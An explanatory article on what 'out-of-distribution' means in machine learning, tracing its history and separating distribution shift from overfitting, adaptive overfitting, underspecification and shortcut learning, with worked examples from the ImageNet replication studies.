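# "Out-of-distribution" as an explanation in machine learning: what the term covers, what it assumes and what could replace it

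## What "out-of-distribution" means and how the phrase spread

In machine learning, data are "out-of-distribution" (OOD) when they come from a different probability distribution than a model's training data. People also use the phrase to explain how a model performs. When an image classifier or language model fails on an input, people often say the input was out-of-distribution. When the model does well on an unfamiliar input, they say it generalizes out-of-distribution, or that the input was in-distribution after all.

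One set of handwriting experiments includes both a failure and a success of this sort. In *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition*, Bastien, Bengio and colleagues (2010) trained neural networks to sort images of single characters into 62 classes (the digits and the upper-case and lower-case letters). A deep network (one with several layers of learned features) trained on clean scans misclassified 23.7% of a clean test set and 65.2% of characters that a program had slanted, stretched and pinched. A network of the same design trained on distorted characters misclassified only 17.1% of the clean test set, slightly less than the 18.2% that paid human readers got wrong.

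Training and test images came from different distributions in both cases, so "out-of-distribution" describes the failure and the success equally well. Other details are more informative. The human readers also did much worse on the distorted characters, with an error rate of 39.4%, so part of the failure probably came from images that are hard for anybody. The successful network trained on about 82 million images, compared with about 650,000 for the other, and its images included machine-printed characters as well as handwriting. The strength of the distortions varied, so its training images probably included some fairly clean characters. Given the same new data, a shallow network's error rate fell only from 24.2% to 23.0%. The test partition that the makers of the database recommend also has a higher proportion of digits than the training partitions, so the 23.7% on the ordinary test was,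 strictly speaking, an out-of-distribution result too.

In cases like these, what does the label add to the observation that a model did worse or better than on its usual test?

### Two distributions and a gap

The standard account starts with a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), which determines how often each kind of pair occurs. For a pedestrian detector on a car, x might be a patch of a camera image and y whether it contains a pedestrian. The training examples are assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is a separate draw from P. P is then the training distribution, and any further draw from it is in-distribution. These definitions assume that such a distribution exists, though some researchers doubt that real data come from one.

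A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. In the simplest version, ℓ(f(x), y) is 0 when the model f answers correctly and 1 when it does not. The risk of f is its average loss over the whole distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected loss is the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw from P. Nobody can compute it directly, because only a sample from P is available. The average loss on the training examples is a poor substitute, since training works by reducing it. Practitioners therefore keep back part of the sample, the held-out set, and measure the average loss there. This estimate can be precise. With 10,000 held-out cases and a true error of 5%, the standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, but that precision applies only to the error on cases drawn from P.

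Let Q, the target distribution, be the distribution of cases on which someone tests or uses the model. Then R_Q(f) is the same average taken over Q, and the gap R_Q(f) − R_P(f) measures how much worse the model does on Q than on P. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P and Q are the same joint distribution of inputs and labels, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), makes the same distinction and illustrates it with a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution, while requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution if they differ statistically from the documents in any way, even if they only have longer sentences or use certain words more often.

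This definition compares P with Q and leaves the model out, but the gap also depends on the model. If P and Q differ only in ways that f ignores, the gap is zero, and if Q contains more easy cases than P, the gap is negative. Tamang and colleagues add that a model trained in the usual way will perform poorly on OOD data. That is often true, but it does not follow from their definition. Because any difference between P and Q is enough, almost every use of a model outside its own held-out set counts as OOD. Held-out examples are i.i.d. draws from exactly the training distribution because someone shuffled a dataset and split it.

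### Three ways for the target to differ

Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University write the risk as a double integral, which makes it easy to see where a change can enter. In the notation used here:

R_P(f) = ∫ p(x) [ ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) dy ] dx

The inner integral is the average loss on inputs that look exactly like x. The outer integral averages over all inputs, weighted by how common each one is. The classical types of shift differ in which part of this formula changes.

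Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the frequency of the inputs, while p(y|x), the relation between input and label, stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) This happens to the pedestrian detector when its owner starts driving at night. Dark images become common, but any given image is as likely as before to have a pedestrian in it. Suppose that the detector errs on 2% of daytime images and 12% of night images, and that 90% of the training images show daylight. Its risk on the training distribution is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If half of the driving is at night, the risk on the target distribution is 7%, even though the detector's error rates on daytime and night images haven't changed.

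Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. For example, the car moves to a country where pedestrians are more common but look much the same. By Bayes' rule, this also changes p(y|x). Suppose that a vague upright shape appears in 80% of the patches that contain a pedestrian and in 10% of those that do not. In the quiet country, where 5% of patches contain a pedestrian, a patch with such a shape contains one with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%, and the best guess is "no". In the busy country, where 30% of patches contain a pedestrian, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), about 77%, and the best guess is "yes", so a detector that learned the right answer in the quiet country now gets it wrong.

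Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. If the authorities decided that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, the images would stay the same but some of the right answers would change, so nobody could discover the change by studying the images. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the real example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of influenza from Google searches. After a while it stopped working because the relationship between the number of searches and the number of sick people had changed.

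Real changes mix these types. At night, for example, there are fewer people in the street as well as less light. Telling the types apart still helps because the remedies differ. Under covariate shift, giving more weight to training images that resemble the new ones can help. According to the notes, this does nothing for label shift, which requires re-weighting by label instead. Under concept shift, the old labels are wrong for some of the new cases, and someone has to collect new labels.

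### From covariate shift to dataset shift

Statisticians had long known that how they collect a sample affects its distribution, and they discussed the problem under names such as selection bias. The term "covariate shift" comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which deals with situations such as sample surveys, where inputs in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the population. To correct for this, the paper weights each observation by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the input's density in the population to its density in the sample, so that cases common in the population but rare in the sample count for more.

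The paper also shows that, for large samples, the density ratio is the best weight if the statistician's model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relationship. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best and the statistician can ignore the shift. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on which stretch of the curve supplies the points, so a change of inputs makes the old line wrong. Someone who fits the right kind of curve gets the same curve from any stretch, apart from sampling noise. In this early work, then, a shift in the inputs could explain a systematic error in the fit only if the model was also too simple.

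Shimodaira later recalled that after a talk, Shun-ichi Amari, a pioneer of information geometry, asked him why it was called covariate shift. Shimodaira answered that he had thought of the term for the title of the 2000 paper, and he took the question as proof that the term had failed to indicate the context as he had intended.

That recollection appears in the closing chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), which grew out of a 2006 workshop. The book uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs in training and in testing, with covariate shift as the simpler case. One of Amos Storkey's first examples in the opening chapter is a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other makers' cameras. Storkey sorts the causes of dataset shift into six kinds.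 The first two are covariate shift and label shift, which he calls "prior probability shift". In sample selection bias, an unknown process rejects some cases before they reach the dataset. With imbalanced data, people create the shift on purpose by evening out the classes for convenience. Domain shift is a change in measurement, and source component shift is a change in the strength of the sources that contribute to the data. Storkey draws a causal diagram for each kind, because the right correction depends on how the data came about.

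The contributors disagreed about how much covariate shift matters. Storkey argued that it makes no difference to a correct model of p(y|x), and that weighting mainly saves computation by allowing the use of a simple model that fits only the region of interest. Masashi Sugiyama considered weighting essential for choosing between models, because covariate shift biases the usual error estimates for exactly those models that are too simple. Arthur Gretton reported that the weighted and unweighted versions differed fairly little when there was plenty of data and cross-validation was done carefully.

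Shai Ben-David raised a deeper objection, calling the bare covariate-shift assumption "practically vacuous". The assumption can hold even if every training example has the label 1 and every test example has the label 0, because one fixed rule could assign 1 throughout the region the training inputs come from and 0 throughout the region the test inputs come from. Nothing learned in the first region would then help in the second. The assumption becomes informative only when someone also restricts the possible labelling rules, for instance by supposing that a linear function approximates them well. If the pedestrian detector's training set contains no night images, assuming that the relation of label to input is unchanged doesn't help it label them.

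Work on covariate shift in that period mostly dealt with a milder situation, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) described as "weak" extrapolation: prediction in a region with few training samples, as opposed to none. Where p(x) is small, the weight q(x)/p(x) can be huge and a handful of examples may dominate the fit, but where p(x) is zero there are no examples to weight.

### Examples that help, inputs to reject, places to perform well

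The phrase "out-of-distribution" was in use by June 2010, the date of the handwriting report, though there may well be earlier instances. Its meaning there is almost the reverse of today's. Bastien and colleagues sought training data from outside the target distribution, such as distorted characters, or letters when the task is to recognize digits. They called these "out-of-distribution examples" and found that deep networks benefit more from them than shallow networks do. Bengio, Bastien and colleagues (2011) put the phrase in the title of the published version, *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples*.

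Six years later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the phrase for inputs to be detected. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, they asked whether one can tell from a classifier's output that a test input is not of the kind the classifier learned from. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Their method flags an input if the largest of these probabilities falls below a threshold.

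The probabilities are unreliable when taken at face value. A network trained to recognize handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But its confidence tended to be even higher for real digits, so comparing scores worked fairly well. Given a random digit and a random noise image, the digit got the higher score about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 95% for a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, tested against pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes from another collection. It was only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal and tested against weblog text, which the paper notes is unusually close to the training distribution.

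In most of these tests, "out-of-distribution" meant that the example came from a different dataset, not that the model got it wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat predicting errors as a separate problem. In one of their tests, for example, they trained a model to classify amateur film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then gave it snippets by professional critics. The task was to flag the snippets as out-of-distribution, whether or not the model classified them correctly.

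By the end of the decade there was yet another use, in which the aim is to perform well on the unfamiliar data. Arjovsky's thesis gives "out of distribution generalization" a formal measure. Let there be a family of environments e, each with its own distribution and its own risk R_e(f). The out-of-distribution risk of a model is its risk in the worst of them:

R_OOD(f) = max over e of R_e(f)

In one of the thesis's examples, a variable x₁ is random noise with variance 1, and the quantity to predict, y, equals x₁ plus more noise of the same variance. A second variable, x₂, equals βy plus noise, again with variance 1, and β differs between environments. In two training environments, with β = 10 and β = 20, predicting y as x₂/15 gives a mean squared error of about 0.23, while predicting it as x₁ gives 1, so x₂ looks like a much better predictor. But in an environment with β = −200, the x₂ rule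 has an error of about 411, while the x₁ rule still has an error of 1. If β can take any value, the x₂ rule's error has no upper limit. A learner could have suspected that the x₂ rule was unreliable, since the relation between x₂ and y differed between the two training environments.

Arjovsky's better-known example is a thought experiment in which a network is trained on pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network then fails on cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to classify by the colour of the landscape. In the terms of the previous section, this differs from the example with x₁ and x₂, where the relation of label to input changes along with the inputs. Here the animal's shape determines the label in every picture, and only the frequency of the backgrounds changes. Arjovsky remarks that a network trained on unlimited data from just one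 environment would rely on shape, which is always right, rather than background, which is right nine times in ten. The failure therefore depends on limited data and a very flexible model as well as the change of background.

The thesis states that the general problem has no solution without assumptions about how the environments are related, because the test data could be arbitrary. A claim that a model generalizes out-of-distribution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environments.

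Detection and generalization can call for opposite behaviour on the same input. A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats should still answer "dog" when shown a dog in a raincoat, but it should decline to answer when shown a fox, because neither label is right. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes this distinction, treating covariate shift as a test of generalization and new classes as a test of detection. But *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) counts every sample from a differing test distribution as out-of-distribution data to separate from the rest, which would include the dog in the raincoat. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the practice of trying to detect covariate-shifted images began with a 2020 method, and other researchers later objected that a model ought to generalize to such images.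 A more recent review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), leaves generalization outside its scope and reserves "OOD" for inputs that differ "significantly" from the training inputs, a qualifier that the standard definition doesn't contain. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity lets people overestimate their progress.

The names for the types of shift have also become less consistent. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "semantic (label) shift" for the appearance of new classes, which Tamang and colleagues call "concept shift". Earlier, "label shift" meant only a change in the proportions of known classes, and "concept shift" meant a change in the right answer for the same input.

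### What the learner sees of the target

"Out-of-distribution" also came to cover research programmes older than the phrase. Transfer learning is the reuse of what a model learned on one task or dataset to learn another. In 2009, Storkey still distinguished it from dataset shift because transfer learning draws on a variety of earlier environments to help in a new one, while dataset shift usually concerns just two, closely related environments. Domain adaptation is learning for a particular target distribution with the help of some data from it, and domain generalization is learning for a target from which no data are available. Tamang and colleagues place transfer learning, domain adaptation and domain generalization under the heading of OOD data, as ways of handling covariate shift, and compare the data available to each.

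| Setting | What the learner sees of the target Q | What this allows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Some inputs with labels | Further training on target cases; with some labels set aside, a direct estimate of R_Q(f) | Little, if the labelled cases are typical and numerous |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs, usually without labels | Comparing the inputs of P and Q; re-weighting; finding features on which the two look alike | Whether the relation of label to input has changed |
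| Domain generalization | Nothing | Training on several sources and looking for what they have in common | How the inputs and the labels of Q differ from those of P |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Tamang and colleagues describe domain adaptation as a subset of transfer learning, and they mention versions of it that use some target labels. But the middle columns show real differences in difficulty, which are easy to miss when a single name covers every case.

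Suppose the maker of the pedestrian detector announces good out-of-distribution performance in a new city. If engineers continued training it on a thousand labelled images from that city, the detector adapted with little extra training. It is then unclear in what sense the city is out-of-distribution, since images from it are now part of the training data. If the engineers had only unlabelled footage, they could match the look of the new streets, but they had to assume that the labelling rule was the same. If they had no data from the city, the result is more impressive but harder to count on for the next city, because success there depends on that city resembling the ones used in training.

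The same goes for failures. A detector that does badly in a city its makers had no data from may only need some data from that city. One that still does badly after further training on a thousand labelled local images has a different problem, perhaps too few examples or images too blurred for anyone to read. "It was out-of-distribution" could be said of either failure. Storkey thought that one has to look at the target sooner or later anyway, and that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would correct for dataset shift without ever checking the results in the test domain.

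The term has continued to broaden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, covers models of shift, limits on adaptation, invariant training, detection of odd inputs, confidence calibration and language model behaviour in a single chapter. People use the phrase most loosely when they talk about language models. The training text is so large and varied, and developers publish so little about it, that hardly anyone who calls a prompt out-of-distribution could say what P is. People often mean that the prompt is strange or difficult, or just that the model answered it badly.

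## When a model fails: overfitting, underspecification and shift under one name

The usual evidence that a model failed because its inputs were out-of-distribution is that it scored well in testing and worse in use. More measurements can change that conclusion. Suppose the pedestrian detector is right on 98% of its training images and on 92% of a test set that its engineers have used for years to choose between versions. The engineers then collect new images on the same streets, with the same cameras and in the same mix of weather, and the detector gets 89% of them right. In customers' cars, it gets 80% right.

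The detector's accuracy falls by 18 points between training and use. Six of those points, from 98% to 92%, are overfitting, because the detector fitted peculiarities of its training images. Three more, from 92% to 89%, are adaptive overfitting, because the engineers kept whichever version did best on the test set, and some versions did well there by luck. The remaining 9 points come from a difference between the streets in the training data and the streets where customers drive, so "out-of-distribution" describes only half of the fall.

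Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when nobody does anything improper. On a test set of 1,000 images, a detector with a true accuracy of 89% will typically score within a point or so of that. But if the engineers try 500 versions, all equally accurate and all making unrelated mistakes, the best score will be about 92% by chance. With 10,000 test images, it would be only about 90%.

Calling the 6-point gap overfitting is also a simplification. A flexible model can memorise the labels of training images that are too blurred for anyone to read, but no model can do that for new images, so some of the gap would remain however well the engineers trained the model. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list four technical sources of failure in data mining, and only one of them, changing relationships, involves a shift. The other three are overfitting, features with little bearing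 on the outcome, and the difficulty of learning how a large number of variables relate.

### The ImageNet replication

Figures like the 89% are rare because they require new data from exactly the same source as the original data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) came as close as they could to collecting such data for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten. Both are among the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning, and researchers had been choosing models by their scores on them for almost ten years.

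For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr, as the original makers had done, for images from a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate images for a class and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, which is higher for a clear picture of a throne than for a doubtful one. The grids also contained images from the original test set, so the team could estimate the spread of selection frequencies in that set. They drew ten new images per class to match that spread and removed wrong labels by hand. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals, so if anything they looked slightly easier.

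Every model did worse on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. If Ê is the error rate measured on a test set, P the distribution behind the old test set and Q the distribution behind the new one, then

Ê_new − Ê_old = (R_P − Ê_old) + (R_Q − R_P) + (Ê_new − R_Q)

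The term R_P − Ê_old is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reuse has made the old score too optimistic. R_Q − R_P is the effect of shift. Ê_new − R_Q is sampling error, which with 10,000 images is at most about 1 point either way, far too little to explain the drop. The rest of the drop comes from reuse, shift or both, but nobody can separate their effects for a single model because R_P is unknown.

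The team therefore compared many models from a decade of research. Later models had been through more rounds of selection on the same test images, so if reuse had inflated the scores, they should have lost the most. Instead they lost slightly less, with AlexNet, an early deep network, falling by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had shown the same pattern in a smaller experiment. As the 2019 paper acknowledges, this comparison would miss the effect of reuse if it inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

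The team's explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To support this, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they took only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original. When they took the ten most-selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points above. All three new test sets contained correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. This makes it hard to say what "the ImageNet distribution" is, or which images lie outside it.

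Other benchmarks also held up well against reuse. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of adaptive overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little overfitting in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. It compared public rankings with final ones, which rest on data that competitors could not test against. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the success of public test sets as unexpected. One reason for it may be that popular models make similar mistakes. In the calculation with 500 versions of the detector, the luckiest gained 3 points because the versions' mistakes were unrelated. If all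 the versions failed on the same images, their scores would be about the same, and picking the best one would gain little from luck.

### How the new images came to be harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses coins to explain a flaw in the matching by selection frequency. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and a much larger pile contains fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, you will keep about one in a thousand of them. These have the same record as the trick coins, but if you flip them again, about half will land tails.

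Ten workers' opinions of an image are a noisy measurement in the same way. The Flickr candidates included many mediocre images, so a candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was quite likely a mediocre image whose count was high by chance. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered for quality, so one with the same count was more likely a good image whose count was low by chance. Matching the two sets on this count made the new test set harder than the old one, even though the noise was not biased toward either.

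Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which n workers judge each image. A share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. The parameters α and β describe the spread of the candidates' selection frequencies. With α = β = 2, the share that follows the unfiltered distribution is 4 images in 14 for ten workers and 4 in 44 for forty. In the original team's raw data, matching with five workers' judgments instead of ten raised the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as the model predicts.

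When Engstrom and colleagues had forty new workers judge each image, the selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images no longer looked easier. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the second team screened its workers. They then weighted the new images to match the originals' selection frequencies. This cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the noise that remains even with forty workers cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

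Recht and colleagues had guessed correctly that the images were harder, and about 8 of the 11.7 points now have a specific cause. That cause is a shift that came from how the researchers selected images, not from any change in what people photograph. "Out-of-distribution" was therefore true throughout, but the label didn't help anyone find the cause.

The correction also weakened the case against adaptive overfitting. After it, each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one, which is no clear evidence that the gap between the two scores shrinks or grows for later models. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come from shift, adaptive overfitting or some further bias (a few workers may select more images than others). Separating shift from adaptive overfitting would require a score on a fresh sample from the original distribution, equivalent to the detector's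 89%, and neither team had one.

### Equal scores, different models

Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights, so the same procedure can produce a different model each time. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Those models may behave differently on Q, but because they have about the same R_P, nobody can tell from the held-out score which kind the procedure has produced.

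The paper distinguishes underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the task. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around lesions they judge cancerous. In a dataset of such photographs, the most accurate model has to use the ink, because it carries information from the doctor that may not be visible in the skin. Every well-trained model will then share this fault and fail on unmarked lesions. When a problem is underspecified, a model without the fault would score just as well, but nothing in training favours it.

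D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The researchers tested all 50 on corrupted versions of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

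| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varies about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images is almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones. Still, the spread of 2.4 points is small compared with the 56-point fall that all the copies share, so the experiment explains why one copy does better than another much more than why they all do badly. D'Amour and colleagues consider changing the seed a conservative test, because it produces only some of the models that would score equally well on ordinary images. A larger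 network, pretrained on many more images, kept 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images, so much of ResNet-50's fall was avoidable.

The spread between copies matters more in some applications. The team trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on that camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera doesn't fully explain the difference. Two copies predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth.

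The language model BERT gave a similar result. The researchers trained it five times from scratch and adapted each version twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All hundred resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and this correlation was nearly unrelated to accuracy. Some models relied on stereotypes much more than others, and stereotypes evidently weren't necessary for a good score.

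This kind of difference can appear without a new distribution. Ten copies of a system for classifying skin conditions had similar overall accuracy on the standard test set, but their accuracy varied more for patients with skin type IV on a six-point scale. The paper treats this finding as exploratory because chance could explain the variation for the other skin types.

### Failing on familiar ground

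Roboticists have complained about the label too. According to *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, well-engineered training produces models that do well on new draws from the training distribution, so people often attribute a model's failures to OOD data "in a catch-all manner". The paper offers two ways of thinking about such failures. One compares distributions, as the standard definition does, and suits questions about averages, such as how much a model's expected loss will rise. The other, which the paper calls functional uncertainty, concerns where a particular model's individual predictions deserve confidence.

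A model may do badly on rare inputs even when P and Q are identical. Suppose that one street image in 20,000 shows somebody pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, and that a pedestrian detector was trained on 10,000 images. The chance that its training set contains no such scene is about 61%. A million new images from the same distribution will include about 50 of these scenes, and the detector may miss the person in every one. Those misses could put people in danger, but they would add only 0.005 percentage points to the error rate, so the problem would hardly show up in a held-out test.

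People would probably still call the wardrobe out-of-distribution, meaning that it was unlike anything in the training images. They would be right about the sample but wrong about P, so the remedy is more data from the old streets, or data chosen to include unusual scenes. Re-weighting the existing images would do nothing. Whether a car's software brakes for an object it cannot identify also matters more to safety than the detector's average accuracy, which is why the paper recommends that roboticists assess the whole system.

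### Shortcuts

In other cases a real shift only exposes something the model had already learned. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned to classify by location.

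A shortcut, in the paper's sense, is a decision rule that works on held-out data from the training distribution but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would succeed. It differs in this way from overfitting, which a held-out test can detect. In the stars and moons example, location and shape both fit the training data perfectly, so no amount of such data could have shown the network which one was intended. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. The same change of test images would have done little harm to such a network, so the shift alone doesn't explain the failure.

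The paper's medical example is a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Suppose, for illustration, that two hospitals supply equally many scans, and that 30% of the scans from one show pneumonia but only 2% from the other. A program that looks only at the token, and scores every scan from the first hospital higher, will rank a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it 76% of the time (counting ties as half). At a single new hospital it will manage 50%, which is no better than chance.

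A program that relies on the token could not detect pneumonia well at the old hospitals either. Using it only at those hospitals would restore its score but leave the fault in place. Taking the token out of the training images would at least remove that shortcut. "The scans were out-of-distribution" is a fair explanation of why the score fell at the new hospital, but an explanation of why the program cannot recognise pneumonia has to mention the token.

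Shortcuts overlap with underspecification. In the BERT experiment, for example, the copies of the model relied on stereotypes to very different degrees. Shortcuts can also come from a conflict like the one over ink marks. In that case, a model can't score well without them, so retraining with new random seeds won't help.

### What a known change explains

Shift can still be a correct explanation. When researchers change one known thing about a model's inputs and its accuracy drops, the change caused the drop. The pixelated ImageNet pictures show the same objects and have the same labels as the originals, and the same 50 networks classified both. Pixelation lowered those networks' accuracy by 56 points. It lowered the larger network's accuracy by only about 31, so shift is part of the explanation and the networks' own weaknesses are another part.

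The effect of a shift can also be very regular. Miller reports results for more than 100,000 models on over 60 shifts in images and text. In most cases, accuracy on the new data followed a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the old, across different architectures, training methods and amounts of data. For the ImageNet replication, Recht and colleagues give the line as

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

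For the network Inception v3, which scored 78.0% on the old test set, the formula gives 66.4% on the new one, and the measured score was 66.1%. The line was fitted to sixty-odd networks including this one, so the close match doesn't show how well it predicts the scores of other models. Still, someone who knew the line could have estimated a new model's drop in accuracy before testing it on the new set, which most uses of "out-of-distribution" don't allow.

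Recht and colleagues sketch how such a line might arise. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and that a model with skill s classifies it correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The model's accuracy on the whole test set is then

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If image difficulty has standard deviation σ = 1 and its mean μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a model with skill 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and that of a model with skill 1.5 falls from 86% to 76%. The better model stays ahead and loses less accuracy, although both face the same change and neither has special protection against it. Harder images could also hide a little adaptive overfitting in later models, because later models tend to be better and so lose less accuracy when difficulty rises. Recht and colleagues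 stress that this is an illustration and not the true explanation.

Miller concludes that sensitivity to shift is probably a property of the benchmark datasets, and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it. If almost every model loses as much as the line predicts, it is reasonable to blame the change in the data rather than a defect in any one model. D'Amour and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their 50 copies had nearly identical ordinary scores, and a line can't predict much from differences that small.

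But researchers have to fit the line separately for each shift. Its slope is 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and for some shifts the relationship is weaker. The published drops in accuracy are also a biased sample of how shifts affect models. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to prefer tests on which most current models struggle, and one well-known test, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that several leading models got wrong. Choosing tests this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary change does harm. Accuracy rose on the set of most-selected ImageNet images, which was also a shift.

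### Telling the causes apart

The causes respond to different experiments, most of which engineers can run on a model that has already failed.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Score the model on untouched cases from the training source, then repeat with more training data | A gap to the training score that shrinks as the data grow |
| Adaptive overfitting | Score many versions on a fresh sample from the same source | The versions that went through the most selection lose the most |
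| Biased choice of new test cases | Have new annotators repeat the measurement behind the matching | Old and new cases no longer match |
| Underspecification | Retrain with new random seeds | Scores agree on the old test and spread out on the new cases |
| Too few examples of a rare kind | Score that kind separately within data from the training source | Errors there too, which disappear after training on more such examples |
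| Shortcut | Remove or shuffle the suspected cue and leave everything else alone | Accuracy falls although the right answers are the same |
| Shift | Compare labelled cases from the place of use with a fresh sample from the old source | The model does worse on the cases from the place of use |

The engineers should first test the pedestrian detector on a fresh sample from the old streets. Without that test, they would see a fall from 92% to 80% and attribute all 12 points to shift, although 3 of them have nothing to do with the new streets. Dividing the other 9 points among kinds of shift requires further methods.

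Some checks can mislead when used alone. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier will detect a shift too subtle for people to notice, but it will also react to harmless differences, such as a new camera's date stamp, and it will miss a change in the right answers if the images stay the same. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) proposes a statistical test that compares average performance on the training data with average performance on other data. Without overfitting, both should be close to the true average, and so to each other. A large difference is a warning sign of overfitting, but the paper notes that distribution shift may also trigger the test.

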